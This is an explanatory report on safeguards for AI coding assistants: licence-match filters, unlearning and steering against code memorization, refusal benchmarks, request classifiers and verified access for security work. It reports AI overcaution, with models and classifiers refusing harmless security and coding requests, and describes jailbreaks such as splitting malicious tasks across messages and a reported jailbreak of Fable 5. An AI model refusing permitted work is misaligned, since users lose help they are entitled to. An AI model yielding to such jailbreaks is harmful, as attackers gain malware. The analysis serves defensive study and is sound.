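GitHub's Copilot compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters or roughly four lines, against an index of all public repositories on GitHub. The customer decides whether Copilot discards matching suggestions or displays them with links to the matching files and the name of any licence it finds. According to GitHub's documentation, matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions. At a rate of 0.5%, a developer who received 200 suggestions a day would have about one match a day.

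The check has to be fast because it runs while the developer is typing. GitHub's announcement of the feature gives a limit of 10 to 20 milliseconds for searching billions of files. Customers have a financial reason to use the check, because GitHub promises to cover certain legal claims if they block matching suggestions. GitHub has extended this promise to business customers who allow matches but comply with the licences shown.

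The index leaves out private repositories and all code outside GitHub, so Copilot could reproduce a program from a company's own website without flagging it. GitHub refreshes the index only every few months, so it may also lack recent code. When a customer allows matches in the editor, Copilot reports them only for suggestions that the developer accepts without changes.

Coding agents make the reports easier to overlook. When Copilot's cloud agent writes matching code, the notice appears in the session log, so a developer who delegates a whole task and reads only the finished code may never see it. A company could avoid this by having its automated tests block any change with an unresolved match.

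### Why near-copies get through

*Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) showed that blocking exact copies does not stop a model from reproducing its training data. Even when users did not try to get around the filter, Copilot sometimes produced copies that passed it because they differed from the original in capitalisation, spacing or small errors.

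Copilot's filter was not public, so the researchers built a stricter one for GPT-Neo, a family of open models. Before the model writes each token, their software checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence from a stored list of frequently repeated training text. If so, the model must choose another token. The list takes up 1.6 gigabytes for an 800-gigabyte training set, and the filter never misses a sequence on it.

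The models still produced close copies, because changing one token in every ten or so is enough to satisfy the rule. In a separate test without the filter, near-copies of the training data were up to twice as common as exact copies. An output counted as a near-copy if it scored above 0.75 on BLEU, which measures how many short sequences two texts share on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper cautions that this threshold can both overcount and undercount copying, so a filter based on it could block some original work.

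These experiments used models from 2022, and Copilot's filter may have changed since. But the weakness applies to any filter that requires an exact match.

### Searching for changed copies

A more tolerant search could find code even after a model has renamed its variables. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) describe a two-stage search of this kind in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*. A model called SourceTracker turns the generated fragment into a list of 1,024 numbers, and a database returns the 100 stored programs whose lists are most similar. An older method, Winnowing, then compares the fragment with those 100 programs in more detail.

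Winnowing removes spaces and comments, then converts every run of five characters into a number. It keeps the smallest number from each group of four consecutive numbers, and these are the program's fingerprints. The similarity of two programs is the number of fingerprints they share divided by the total number of distinct fingerprints across the two. If each program has 20 fingerprints and they share 15, the similarity is 15/25, or 60%. Renaming a variable changes only the fingerprints near that name, while an exact search no longer matches wherever the name appears.

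Gurioli and colleagues tested the system on fragments cut from 100,000 known programs, often with some names replaced by random text. A search scores 100% for ranking the true source first, 50% for ranking it second, and so on. The table shows average scores.

| Length of fragment | Exact search | Winnowing alone | SourceTracker and Winnowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1% | 20.4% | 10.5% |
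| 30 tokens | 39.2% | 68.3% | 68.9% |
| 60 tokens | 44.3% | 84.2% | 89.6% |
| 120 tokens | 53.4% | 91.3% | 95.4% |

For fragments of 60 tokens (about six lines), the combined system scored about twice as high as exact search. The comparison is slightly unfair because exact search was tested only on fragments from the set with renaming, while the other methods also received unchanged ones. This is unlikely to explain the gap, since the combined system's average score fell by only four points when the researchers made renaming six times as likely.

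The main advantage over Winnowing alone is speed. Winnowing's search time grows in proportion to the amount of code, whereas the researchers estimate, by extrapolating from much smaller collections, that their database could search 100 billion programs in milliseconds.

A filter would also have to recognize when code has no source to report. Every fragment in this experiment came from a program in the database, so the scores do not show how often the system would wrongly attribute original code to a similar program. The experiment did not include heavier rewriting, such as reordered statements. The search also requires access to the model's training data, which most providers do not publish, although a provider could search its own.

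### Finding the licence

*CodeGenLink* (Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues, 2025) searches the web, so it doesn't need training data. This Copilot extension uses a language model to find pages related to the generated code, extracts any code on them, and keeps the links whose code is similar enough to the generated code. It then looks for a licence in the repository's records or files, or in the website's general terms. Code on Stack Overflow, for example, has a Creative Commons licence.

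The similarity check is essential because most of the links the language model returns are poor. Across 201 programming tasks, the model returned 541 links, and reviewers rated only 43 as highly relevant. Every link the tool displayed was correct when the check used the strictest setting of clone detection, which looks for duplicated code. When it used the loosest setting of a general text similarity measure, only 58% were correct on one of the two sets of tasks. Nobody knows how many true sources the tool missed, because no dataset records where generated code came from.

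CodeGenLink found a licence for 44% of the links, and 93% of those licences were correct. Many of the other links led to blogs and tutorials that stated no clear licence. Some errors came from pages where the licence covered the article but not the code in it. The tool can help a developer investigate a suspicious passage, but finding no licence does not mean the code is free to use.

### Training a model to forget a program

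Unlearning a whole program is harder than unlearning a key, because most of its tokens are ordinary code that the model needs elsewhere. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, tried gradient ascent and three other existing methods on copyrighted files. The methods scored about 90% on the paper's measure of forgetting, but the models lost more than 60% of their coding ability. Some models wrote only line breaks or refused to write code at all.

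Their own method, PROD, teaches the model what to write instead. For each token in the file, software records the probability the original model gives to every possible next token. It sets the real token's probability to zero, removes the least likely alternatives, and scales up the rest so they add up to one. Training then moves the model towards these new probabilities.

Suppose the file's next token is `total`. The table shows how PROD would calculate the new probabilities.

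| Next token | Original model | Without the real token | Without unlikely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total` | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| `sum` | 12% | 60% | 67% |
| `result` | 6% | 30% | 33% |
| All others | 2% | 10% | 0% |

The model is still twice as likely to write `sum` as `result`, so it should continue with sensible code. Training also has a fixed target, which gradient ascent lacks.

The researchers first trained CodeLlama-7B on 100 files so that it would memorise them, then applied PROD. To test it, they gave the model the first half of each file and compared its continuation with the real second half. PROD kept more coding ability than the other methods at a similar level of forgetting, and three other models showed the same pattern. When the researchers tried to recover the files by supplying their opening text, the output's similarity to the original was about 0.05 with PROD and above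 0.3 with every other method. To avoid counting a broken model as a success, they included only models that had kept at least 60% of their coding ability.

Forgetting whole files still reduced the model's coding ability more than the study's other two tasks, forgetting insecure passages and forgetting outdated function calls. The longer the code the model had to forget, the more its general ability declined.

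### Steering a model away from a program

*UNBIND* (September 2026) applies a form of activation steering at one layer. It uses one direction to detect the protected code and another to suppress it, because the features that identify a program may not be the ones that lead the model to write it.

The researchers compare activations for the protected code with activations for other code, looking for a detector direction, *w*, along which the two groups are far apart relative to the variation within each group. Subtracting one group's average from the other's, as many steering methods do, could give a direction along which the groups overlap so much that the detector often responds to harmless code.

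The researchers use gradients to choose the output direction, *v*, so that subtracting it should make the protected code's tokens less likely.

A gate decides where to intervene. For each token, software calculates *a*, the amount by which the detector's score exceeds its average on other code. If *a* reaches a threshold, the software replaces the activations *h* with

*h* − *κav*,

where *κ* sets the strength. Otherwise, it changes nothing. Suppose the average score is 2, the threshold is 1 and *κ* is 20. A token that scores 2.5 exceeds the average by only 0.5, so its activations stay the same. A token that scores 5 exceeds it by 3, so the software subtracts 60 times *v*.

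Both the gate and the second direction were necessary. When the researchers applied the change to every token, the models in three of the four experiments solved none of the 378 short programming tasks in MBPP+. When the researchers used the detector direction for both purposes, the models reproduced more of the protected code in all four experiments.

Each experiment paired one of two models with one of two code collections and covered 300 pieces of protected Python code. The full method reduced reproduction, as measured by BLEU, by 97.3% to 99.1%. When the researchers repeatedly tried to extract each piece, the method cut the number that yielded an exact copy of at least 50 tokens from between 188 and 262 to between 0 and 2. With the method, the models solved at most six fewer MBPP+ problems and at most two fewer of the 164 problems in HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval.

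The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on one of the collections.

| Model | Similarity to protected code (BLEU) | Pieces with an exact copy of 50 or more tokens | MBPP+ problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the protected code | 0.485 | 201 of 300 | 225 of 378 |
| Same training without that code | 0.091 | 11 of 300 | 227 of 378 |
| PROD | 0.230 | 63 of 300 | 212 of 378 |
| UNBIND | 0.004 | 0 of 300 | 219 of 378 |

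The comparison with PROD is not entirely fair. PROD reduced reproduction by only 10% to 53% across the four experiments, but the researchers did not use its default settings. They added a penalty for the real token, which Jiang and colleagues had found harmful, and trained for little more than one pass through the protected code instead of ten.

UNBIND also scores much lower than the model trained without the protected code, which means its output resembles the originals less than that model's does. The method may be producing strange or broken code where it intervenes, instead of a sensible alternative. General programming scores would not show this, because the gate rarely opens on unrelated tasks.

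As with PROD, the researchers trained the models on the protected code shortly before suppressing it. Code that a model memorised during its original training, perhaps from hundreds of copies, could be harder to suppress. The weights also still contain the protected code, so removing the intervention ends the protection.

### When a rights holder objects

Suppose a programmer discovers that a hosted model reproduces her GPL-licensed scheduling library without its notices. The provider has already released the model, and she wants the copying to stop.

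| | Exact-match filter | PROD | UNBIND |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider has to do | Add the library to the index | Retrain and retest the model | Calculate new directions and retest |
| Near-copies | Often get through | Less likely | Less likely |
| Reuse that follows the licence | Can allow it and show the licence | Suppressed too | Suppressed too |
| Downloaded copies of the model | User can leave out the filter | Change stays in the weights | User can remove the intervention |

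The filter is the fastest response. If the library is in a public GitHub repository, Copilot's index may already include it. If it is only on her website, the provider would have to add it. Rather than wait months for the next index refresh, the provider could keep a separate list for such objections. That list would also help if she took the library offline in protest, because the next version of the index might then leave it out even though the model could still reproduce it.

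Unlike unlearning, a filter can also catch code the model never memorized, such as a library that a coding agent copies from a web page or another folder in the user's project. This matters more as agents do more of the coding. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol often tried to fetch a project's original source code.

Unlearning becomes worthwhile if the model keeps producing near-copies that the filter misses. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the forget set could consist of outputs that users have reported as infringing, so the provider would not need to find the library in its training data. But objections would arrive over time, and experiments that removed 100 files or suppressed 300 pieces of code at once do not show how a model would perform after years of separate requests. Unlearning would also stop the model from reproducing the library for users who would copy it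 lawfully, so it makes little sense for code whose owner only wants the notices restored.

Neither approach removes copies that users have already shipped. Copilot's log of accepted matches could help a company find them, if the company had allowed matches and kept the log.

For a model with downloadable weights, only a change to the weights stays in place, and compression or further training may undo even that. The developer can do more before training by leaving out code with restrictive licences. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that the BigCode project reduced more than 102 terabytes of code to 6.4 terabytes with permissive licences for its dataset, The Stack.

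Automated licence detection produces both false positives and false negatives, and the same code may appear in several repositories under different licences. *CodeIPPrompt* (2023) found intellectual property violations in every model it tested and attributes them to restrictively licensed training code. Developers had included some of this code because projects label their licences inconsistently. Even with perfect detection, a filter would still be needed, because most permissive licences require a copyright notice and a model trained only on permissively licensed code can reproduce it without one.

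## Who can judge whether a coding request is malicious?

A provider that hosts its own model is usually in the best position to judge, because it receives the request and can find out who sent it. But it often has to guess, because security professionals and criminals ask for much of the same code.

### One program with two uses

Suppose the program that encrypts every file in a folder also deletes the originals and sends the key to another computer. A company could use it to protect its archives, keeping the key on its own server, while a criminal could run it on a hospital's computers and demand payment for the key. The code could be identical in both cases, which differ in who owns the files, who holds the key and whether the owner agreed.

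The code contains none of this information, so a program can be harmful even if an analyser finds no flaw in it. Fixing the flaws an analyser reports can even make ransomware worse for the victim. For example, an analyser may flag a weak cipher, but replacing it with a strong one removes any chance the victim had of recovering the files without paying.

A provider could also scan the output for known malware. Young and Moody describe a benchmark, RedCode, that grades models' code with VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus products. Such a scan can catch copies of existing malware, but a newly written encryption program may not match any of it.

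Later checks do not help either, because they protect whoever runs them, and an attacker has no reason to run them. The victim's defences act only once the attack has begun, so the provider has the last chance to stop the code before the attacker gets it.

The provider can look for signs of intent in the request, the user and the target. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which the response depends on the user. Somebody asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a tool for building websites. The standard GPT-5.5 declines and offers a scanner for vulnerable versions. If OpenAI has verified the user as a defender, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on.

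In a second example, the user asks to run the exploit against a live web address. GPT-5.5 declines even when the user is a verified defender, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for specialised security teams, builds the attack and tries it on a local copy. The request doesn't show that the user owns the address, so OpenAI has to rely on what it already knows about the account.

### What refusal tests measure

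A model that does well on refusal tests can still do poorly on tests for vulnerable code. *PurpCode* reports that Claude Sonnet 4 responded safely to 99.7% of requests for help with cyberattacks, but only 67.9% of its code for ordinary tasks was secure.

RMCBench, released in 2024, was the first benchmark designed to measure refusal of malicious coding requests. Its results, now dated, cover 11 models tested on 473 requests. The models refused only 28.71% of the requests overall. They refused 40.36% of requests that described a program in words, but only 11.52% of those that supplied code to complete or translate.

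Coding agents were similarly willing to continue malicious work in JAWS-Bench, a 2025 test of seven models. According to Young and Moody, the agents accepted 61% of malicious requests when starting with an empty folder. When the folder already contained an unfinished malicious program, about 71% to 75% of attacks succeeded. Acceptance and attack success are slightly different measures, because an agent can accept a request and still fail to carry it out.

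More recent results come mainly from the companies that make the models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in Claude Code, its coding agent, much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more harmless ones. It also found that Claude Mythos 5.1 refuses malicious coding tasks about as often as other recent Claude models while still helping with legitimate security work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones, though this result is not limited to coding requests. Each company compared its own models on its own tests, so the results do not show whose models refuse more requests for malware.

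### Why refusal rates are hard to compare

Young and Moody reviewed thirteen collections of malicious coding requests, released between 2023 and 2025 and containing from 100 to 12,662 prompts each. Some contain direct requests for malware, some use jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), and others spread a harmful task over several messages.

Results for OpenAI's o4-mini depend heavily on the test, so neither figure below is its general refusal rate. The model refused 7.1% of the requests in CIRCLE, which asks models to run code that uses up a computer's memory, processor time or disk space. Yet it responded safely to 99.6% of the cyberattack requests in the *PurpCode* tests. Those tests gave every model safety instructions and counted a general explanation of an attack as safe, while some of CIRCLE's requests were worded to sound harmless.

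Many collections also mix requests for malicious code, such as "write a keylogger", with requests for knowledge, such as "explain how a keylogger works". Suppose a model refuses 90% of the knowledge requests and 30% of the code requests. It would refuse 42% of prompts on a test where 20% are knowledge requests, and 78% on a test where 80% are. A reader comparing the two scores might think they came from very different models.

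In an unpublished experiment by Young and Moody, thirteen coding models refused nearly all requests for harmful knowledge but fewer of the matching requests for code that an attacker could run immediately. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points.

To separate requests for code from requests for knowledge, Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, collected 3,133 prompts from four earlier benchmarks. Five language models labelled each prompt, and the majority label decided its category. After some cleaning, the bank contained 1,554 code requests, with 388 knowledge requests for comparison. All five models agreed on 69.3% of the original prompts. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.876.

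In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) built a larger version, with 4,748 code requests, from eight benchmarks. A new panel of models gave the same label as the old panel to about 94% of the prompts both labelled. The new panel was not a fully independent check, because Qwen3-Coder-Next appears in both panels, although the paper describes them as having no member in common.

These labels record what a prompt asks for but not why someone would ask for it. One of the eight benchmarks, ASTRA, presents its requests as penetration tests (authorised attacks meant to find weaknesses) or compliance audits. A refusal test counts every helpful answer to such a prompt as a failure, even though a real tester might send the same prompt.

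Another benchmark, Scam2Prompt, contains ordinary requests from developers with no bad intent. In 12.7% to 43.8% of cases, depending on the model, the resulting code contained links to scam websites. Refusing these requests would be the wrong remedy. The researchers identified the links with services such as Google Safe Browsing, and a developer could do the same. This harm resembles an invented package name more than ransomware, because the evidence is in the code and the user wants to find it.

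Graders can also disagree about what counts as a refusal. None of the thirteen collections included a standard measure of agreement among graders on its refusal labels. MalwareBench, one of the thirteen, did compare GPT-4o's grades with experts' grades for 300 responses, and they matched about 80% of the time.

### Training a model to refuse

*PurpCode* describes how to train one model both to write secure code and to refuse malicious requests. In the first stage, the model learns to begin each answer with a short safety analysis of the user's intent and any relevant security rules. The researchers keep only training examples whose final answers pass their automatic checks. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards safe, correct and useful answers to a larger set of prompts, which includes basic security questions so that the model does not learn to refuse everything related to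 hacking.

The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model this way and compared it with the original model and a version trained using SafeCoder, the earlier method for secure code.

| Measure | Original | SafeCoder | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to cyberattack requests | 99.1% | 99.5% | 96.2% |
| Safe responses to attacks devised by university teams | 96.1% | 96.4% | 96.8% |
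| Suitable answers to harmless requests that resemble attacks | 90.1% | 26.3% | 97.9% |
| Programming problems solved (HumanEval+) | 79.9% | 48.8% | 82.4% |

SafeCoder has the best result in the top row, but it gave a suitable answer to only about a quarter of the harmless requests. Some of those failures may not have been refusals, because the grader also rejected irrelevant and unsafe answers, and the model had become much worse at programming. In this comparison, PurpCode mainly helped by refusing fewer harmless requests. The original model already responded safely to nearly all the malicious ones, so there was little room for improvement.

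Jailbreaks are a harder test. A 32-billion-parameter PurpCode model resisted 95.7% of attempts by one automated attack, while Qwen3-32B resisted 14.1%. PurpCode started from an older Qwen model, so PurpCode's training may not explain the whole difference. Against an attack that unfolds over several messages, PurpCode resisted 87.8% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted 95.1%. The researchers suggest that PurpCode did worse because its reinforcement learning covered only single messages.

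Malicious intent is harder to judge in a long conversation because each request can be innocent on its own. A user could ask for code that lists the files in a folder, then for code that encrypts a file, and later for code that uploads a key. Splitting malicious tasks up this way lowered one Qwen model's refusal rate by 54 percentage points in MOCHA, a 2025 benchmark of such tasks.

Training can also teach a model to react to wording instead of intent. In one example from *PurpCode*, a user asks for a Python program that sends an email and adds that the program should ignore security measures, and the model refuses. The user might be planning something harmful, but could also be a student who wants a short example. The model could have written a secure version instead.

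### Removing knowledge of attacks

Unlearning could in principle give stronger protection than refusal, because a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge that the model no longer has. But somebody has to decide what belongs in the forget set. Ransomware and backup tools both need code for reading files, encrypting them and connecting to a server. Defenders analysing malware also need the knowledge that is more specific to attacks, such as how malware avoids detection.

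The success of unlearning is also hard to measure. Young and Moody excluded WMDP-Cyber, a test of hazardous security knowledge, from their review because it uses multiple-choice questions. A model with a low score might still write ransomware from a detailed description, and an agent with internet access could look up the missing facts. Compression or further training might also restore the knowledge, as has happened with other unlearned data.

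A change to the weights also affects every user of that model, so a provider that removed harmful knowledge from it would need a separate, more knowledgeable model for defenders. OpenAI says that it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 and did not intend to make it much more capable. This approach works because the knowledge is still in the model, and OpenAI can choose who gets to use it.

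### Checking requests with a separate classifier

A provider can instead use a second model to check each request and block the dangerous ones. The provider can update this classifier without retraining the main model, and apply different rules to different users.

*BlueCodeAgent* (Guo, Nie and colleagues, 2026) classifies requests using a library of known attacks. The software first generates many malicious requests and rewrites them until they get past other models' safeguards. When a new request arrives, BlueCodeAgent finds the three most similar examples in the library. A language model turns these examples into a few specific rules, which another model applies to the request. The tests used different types of malware from those in the library.

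The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. The malicious requests in each column were altered versions of those in an earlier benchmark.

| Classifier | RedCode requests | RMCBench requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| PurpCode (14B) | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Vote of three models after discussion | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| BlueCodeAgent | 1.00 | 0.99 |

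BlueCodeAgent's scores are nearly perfect, but the test left out the hardest cases, such as distinguishing a criminal's request for an exploit from a penetration tester's. The harmless requests came from MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, so the classifier only had to tell these exercises apart from requests for malware.

BlueCodeAgent can also inspect finished code and run tests in a sandbox to confirm suspected flaws. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its main model, it caught 119 of 140 vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged 50 of 140 safe ones. Claude alone caught 116 and wrongly flagged 54. This part of the system looks for accidental weaknesses, so well-written ransomware could pass.

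Anthropic uses classifiers on both requests and outputs. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic divides security work into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, programs that wipe data, debugging malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
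| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, studying how malware works | Allow, apart from false alarms |

The first category includes encryption for extortion. The classifier cannot identify extortion from the encryption code alone, so it has to look for other signs, such as a request for a ransom note. A criminal who asks only for a program that encrypts a folder could therefore get one, unless Anthropic also refused the same request from people who make backup software.

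For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the material a user supplies as a clue to intent. It lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities but blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers need it more often than defenders do. The rule is easy to apply, but attackers can read the source code of open-source projects, and defenders sometimes have only the compiled version of a product.

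Anthropic also deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. With this margin, fewer dangerous requests get through, and a minor jailbreak may unlock only something low-risk. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than for earlier models.

A reported jailbreak soon led to stricter blocking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. The US government responded on June 12 with export controls on Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government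 lifted the controls on June 30.

The new classifier probably blocked little that attackers couldn't get from other models. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic does, however, have an interest in playing down a jailbreak of its own product.

Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks that takes this into account. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have scored highly, but the same jailbreak would get the lowest rating today because every scanner now detects the flaw.

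### Checking who is asking

Verified access lets a provider block exploit requests from the public while answering them for people whose work requires exploits. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot programme in February, and OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) described its expansion in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. GPT-6 Astra launched with similar limits, and its standard release refuses to write even exploits that only demonstrate a flaw, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI planned to give a group of testers access to advanced security work first, then widen access for defenders through a service called Daybreak Blue.

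Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels since October 2026:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | None |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 users |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 users |

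An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company's own testing team needs much more for Red Team Access, including proof of an established security programme and evidence of its skills. The team must also confirm that somebody with authority over each system approves every test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

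These checks give Anthropic information that no classifier could find in a request, but they cannot prove that a particular target is legitimate. An approved tester could misuse the access, or a criminal could steal the account. Anthropic therefore keeps records of what members do, with some exemptions, and requires security measures such as replacing access keys frequently. At every level, it still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request that states a malicious purpose.

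The requirements also exclude some honest people. An independent researcher, however skilled, cannot get Red Team Access. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar proof must have been in business for at least a year and employ two certified testers. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. This is a serious problem for a company that needs to test a newly discovered flaw at once.

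### Blocked attackers and blocked defenders

Approved members still get some refusals, and people outside the programme get more. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis by unverified users, even though it categorises the study of existing malware as benign for Fable 5. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code about new settings for Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares changes. Claude Code blocked the question as a possible violation of Anthropic's rules on cyber content.

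However, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The bans show that people try to use its models for attacks, but not how many attacks were prevented, because some users may already have got what they wanted and others could have moved to another model. Helton's case is a single example, so it does not show how often defenders lose time to false alarms.

Even a very accurate classifier can block far more defenders than attackers, because most people who ask about security are not criminals. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 security requests, of which 100 are malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 2% of the others would block 99 malicious requests and 1,998 harmless ones, so about 95% of its blocks would be mistakes.

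Those mistakes may be worth accepting if the 99 requests would have led to attacks on hospitals and the attackers could not get the same help elsewhere. They are harder to justify for a request such as the one in the Amazon report, which many other models could answer. Verified access reduces the mistakes by exempting some defenders from the strict rules, which the provider keeps for everyone else.

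People who have the weights of an open-weight model can remove its refusals and run it without a classifier or an identity check. Guo and colleagues, for example, used a publicly available "uncensored" version of Llama 3 to generate some of their test prompts. A hosted provider's safeguards therefore matter most for attacks that its own model can help with and open-weight models cannot.

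## Where are pipeline checks missing or too slow?

Checks are most often missing where nobody is responsible for running them, such as when a non-programmer publishes an application or when a script never enters a shared repository. Elsewhere, checks exist but are too slow. A code editor must show suggestions within a fraction of a second, but a thorough scan takes minutes and a careful human review can take days.

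### How long each check takes

Network delay alone typically takes about 200 milliseconds when a company hosts a code completion model, according to practitioners consulted for *Balancing Latency and Accuracy of Code Completion via Local-Cloud Model Cascading* (2026). Some pattern matches finish in about that time, but scans of whole projects take longer. *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go* (Andersson and Monperrus, 2026) timed several analysers on 328 Go projects with a median of about 59,000 lines, using two processors and 9 gigabytes of memory per run. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) ran CodeQL and other analysers on 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ projects. The table's figures for human review come from one software company, which *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed for 28 months.

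| Step | Time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Inline suggestion | About 200 ms before the model writes anything | Typical network delay for a hosted model |
| Pattern match | About 60 ms | CodeShield's first tier |
| Deeper scan of new code | About 300 ms | CodeShield's second tier |
| Quick scan of a whole project | 16 s (Snyk Code) or 29 s (Gosec) | Medians for Go projects |
| CodeQL, Go | 219 s | Median, cryptography rules only |
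| CodeQL, C and C++ | 73 s, but at least 56 min for the slowest 5% | Median, analysis stage only |
| Sandboxed test | Varies with the project | Time to build the software and run its tests |
| Human review with written comments | Up to about 73 hours for nine in ten changes | First commit to merge, 2026 |

CodeQL is slow partly because it has to build a database of the program first, which took 144 of the 219 seconds in the Go projects. In *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025), CodeQL took 187 and 195 seconds on two other projects, while GPT-4.1 took 4 and 13 seconds to look for vulnerabilities in the same code.

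GitHub has shortened scans by storing a database of the existing code and analysing only what a pull request (a proposed change to a shared project) adds or alters. In repositories where a scan used to take more than seven minutes, the average speedup ranged from 8% for C# to 70% for Python and JavaScript. GitHub extended the method to C, C++ and Go in June 2026. Even if a 70% speedup means 70% less time, a ten-minute scan would still take three minutes, which is acceptable for a pull request but far too long for a code suggestion in the editor.

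A scan can also finish quickly because it skipped part of the work. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, Semgrep reported success in all 20,000 runs, but in 79% of them it had trouble parsing the code or ran out of time on a rule, and in 113 it scanned no files. When CodeQL scanned BlueZ, the standard Bluetooth software for Linux, two of its 98 queries were still running after 12 hours. Without those queries, and with only part of the code extracted, the scan took about a minute. A company that relies on automatic scans should check what each one covered as well as whether it finished.

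### What internal methods cost at run time

Editing a model's weights adds no work when the model runs, because the model does the same calculations with different numbers. Activation steering adds very little. Llama-3.1-8B performs roughly 16 billion calculations for each token, about two per parameter, and adding a steering vector at one layer takes another 4,096. A gate that decides when to steer, like the one in UNBIND, needs a few thousand more. CoSec runs a second model beside the first and can make responses two to three times slower.

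Editing and steering therefore fit within even the tightest time limits. But they require access to the model's weights or activations, so a company that uses somebody else's hosted model can't apply them itself.

### Suggestions in the editor

Completion is still the most widely used feature of Copilot, according to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, and developers expect it to be almost instant. In the experiments on local and cloud models, one way of finding relevant code in a project took 7 milliseconds and another took about 65, so the first was preferred for real-time use. A 60-millisecond pattern match takes about as long as the slower search, a delay that a provider can accept but will notice.

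A full taint analysis would not work well on short code fragments even if it were fast. One alternative is a small model trained to recognise flaws. *SLA-Awareness for AI-assisted coding* (2025) describes DeepVulGuard, which uses such a model to flag vulnerable code while the developer types.

Another option is to scan only the suggestions that developers accept. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports that, with JetBrains' cloud completion service, the editor shows about a third of the suggestions that still match the developer's code when they arrive, and developers accept about 30% of those. A scanner that waits for acceptance therefore processes only about ten of every 100 matching suggestions, and it can take several seconds over each one because the developer can keep typing.

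If the code later goes through a company's normal pipeline, a slower scan can still catch a flaw that the editor didn't check for before the code is released. The developer then loses some time returning to code written hours or days earlier. If the code never reaches a pipeline, the editor may be the only place it is checked.

### Models on the user's own computer

JetBrains' editors also offer suggestions from a small model that runs offline on the developer's computer. A developer working offline loses every check that depends on a remote server. Copilot's licence filter needs an index of all public code on GitHub, which is far too large for a laptop, and a secret scanner cannot check with the issuing service whether a key still works. A list of the roughly 700,000 package names on PyPI would easily fit on a laptop, but it would gradually go out of date.

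Free tools such as Bandit and Gitleaks can run offline, so the main problem is that the user has to install them and act on their warnings. CodeQL may need too much memory to run alongside a language model. In tests by Tang and colleagues, its analysis used a median of about 4 gigabytes and as much as 40.

Small local models invent package names several times as often as the strongest hosted models, so they need checks more. A change to the weights is the only protection that every user gets with the download, although users can undo it.

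### Applications published by people who do not program

A person who describes an application to a coding agent and publishes the result may have no reviewer, no automated tests and no way to judge the code. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) provide the best evidence on such applications in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. They searched GitHub for projects made with Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds applications from plain-language descriptions. They kept 9,041 in which AI had made the first commit and at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. Half of these went from first to last commit in under nine days.

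About 11% of the applications were live on the internet. The researchers chose 200 live web applications at random and had two coding agents audit each one, using two sets of security instructions. After merging duplicate reports, they had 2,125 possible flaws. Another agent tried to confirm these with harmless probes of the live sites, and two researchers then examined the flaws that remained and confirmed 1,186.

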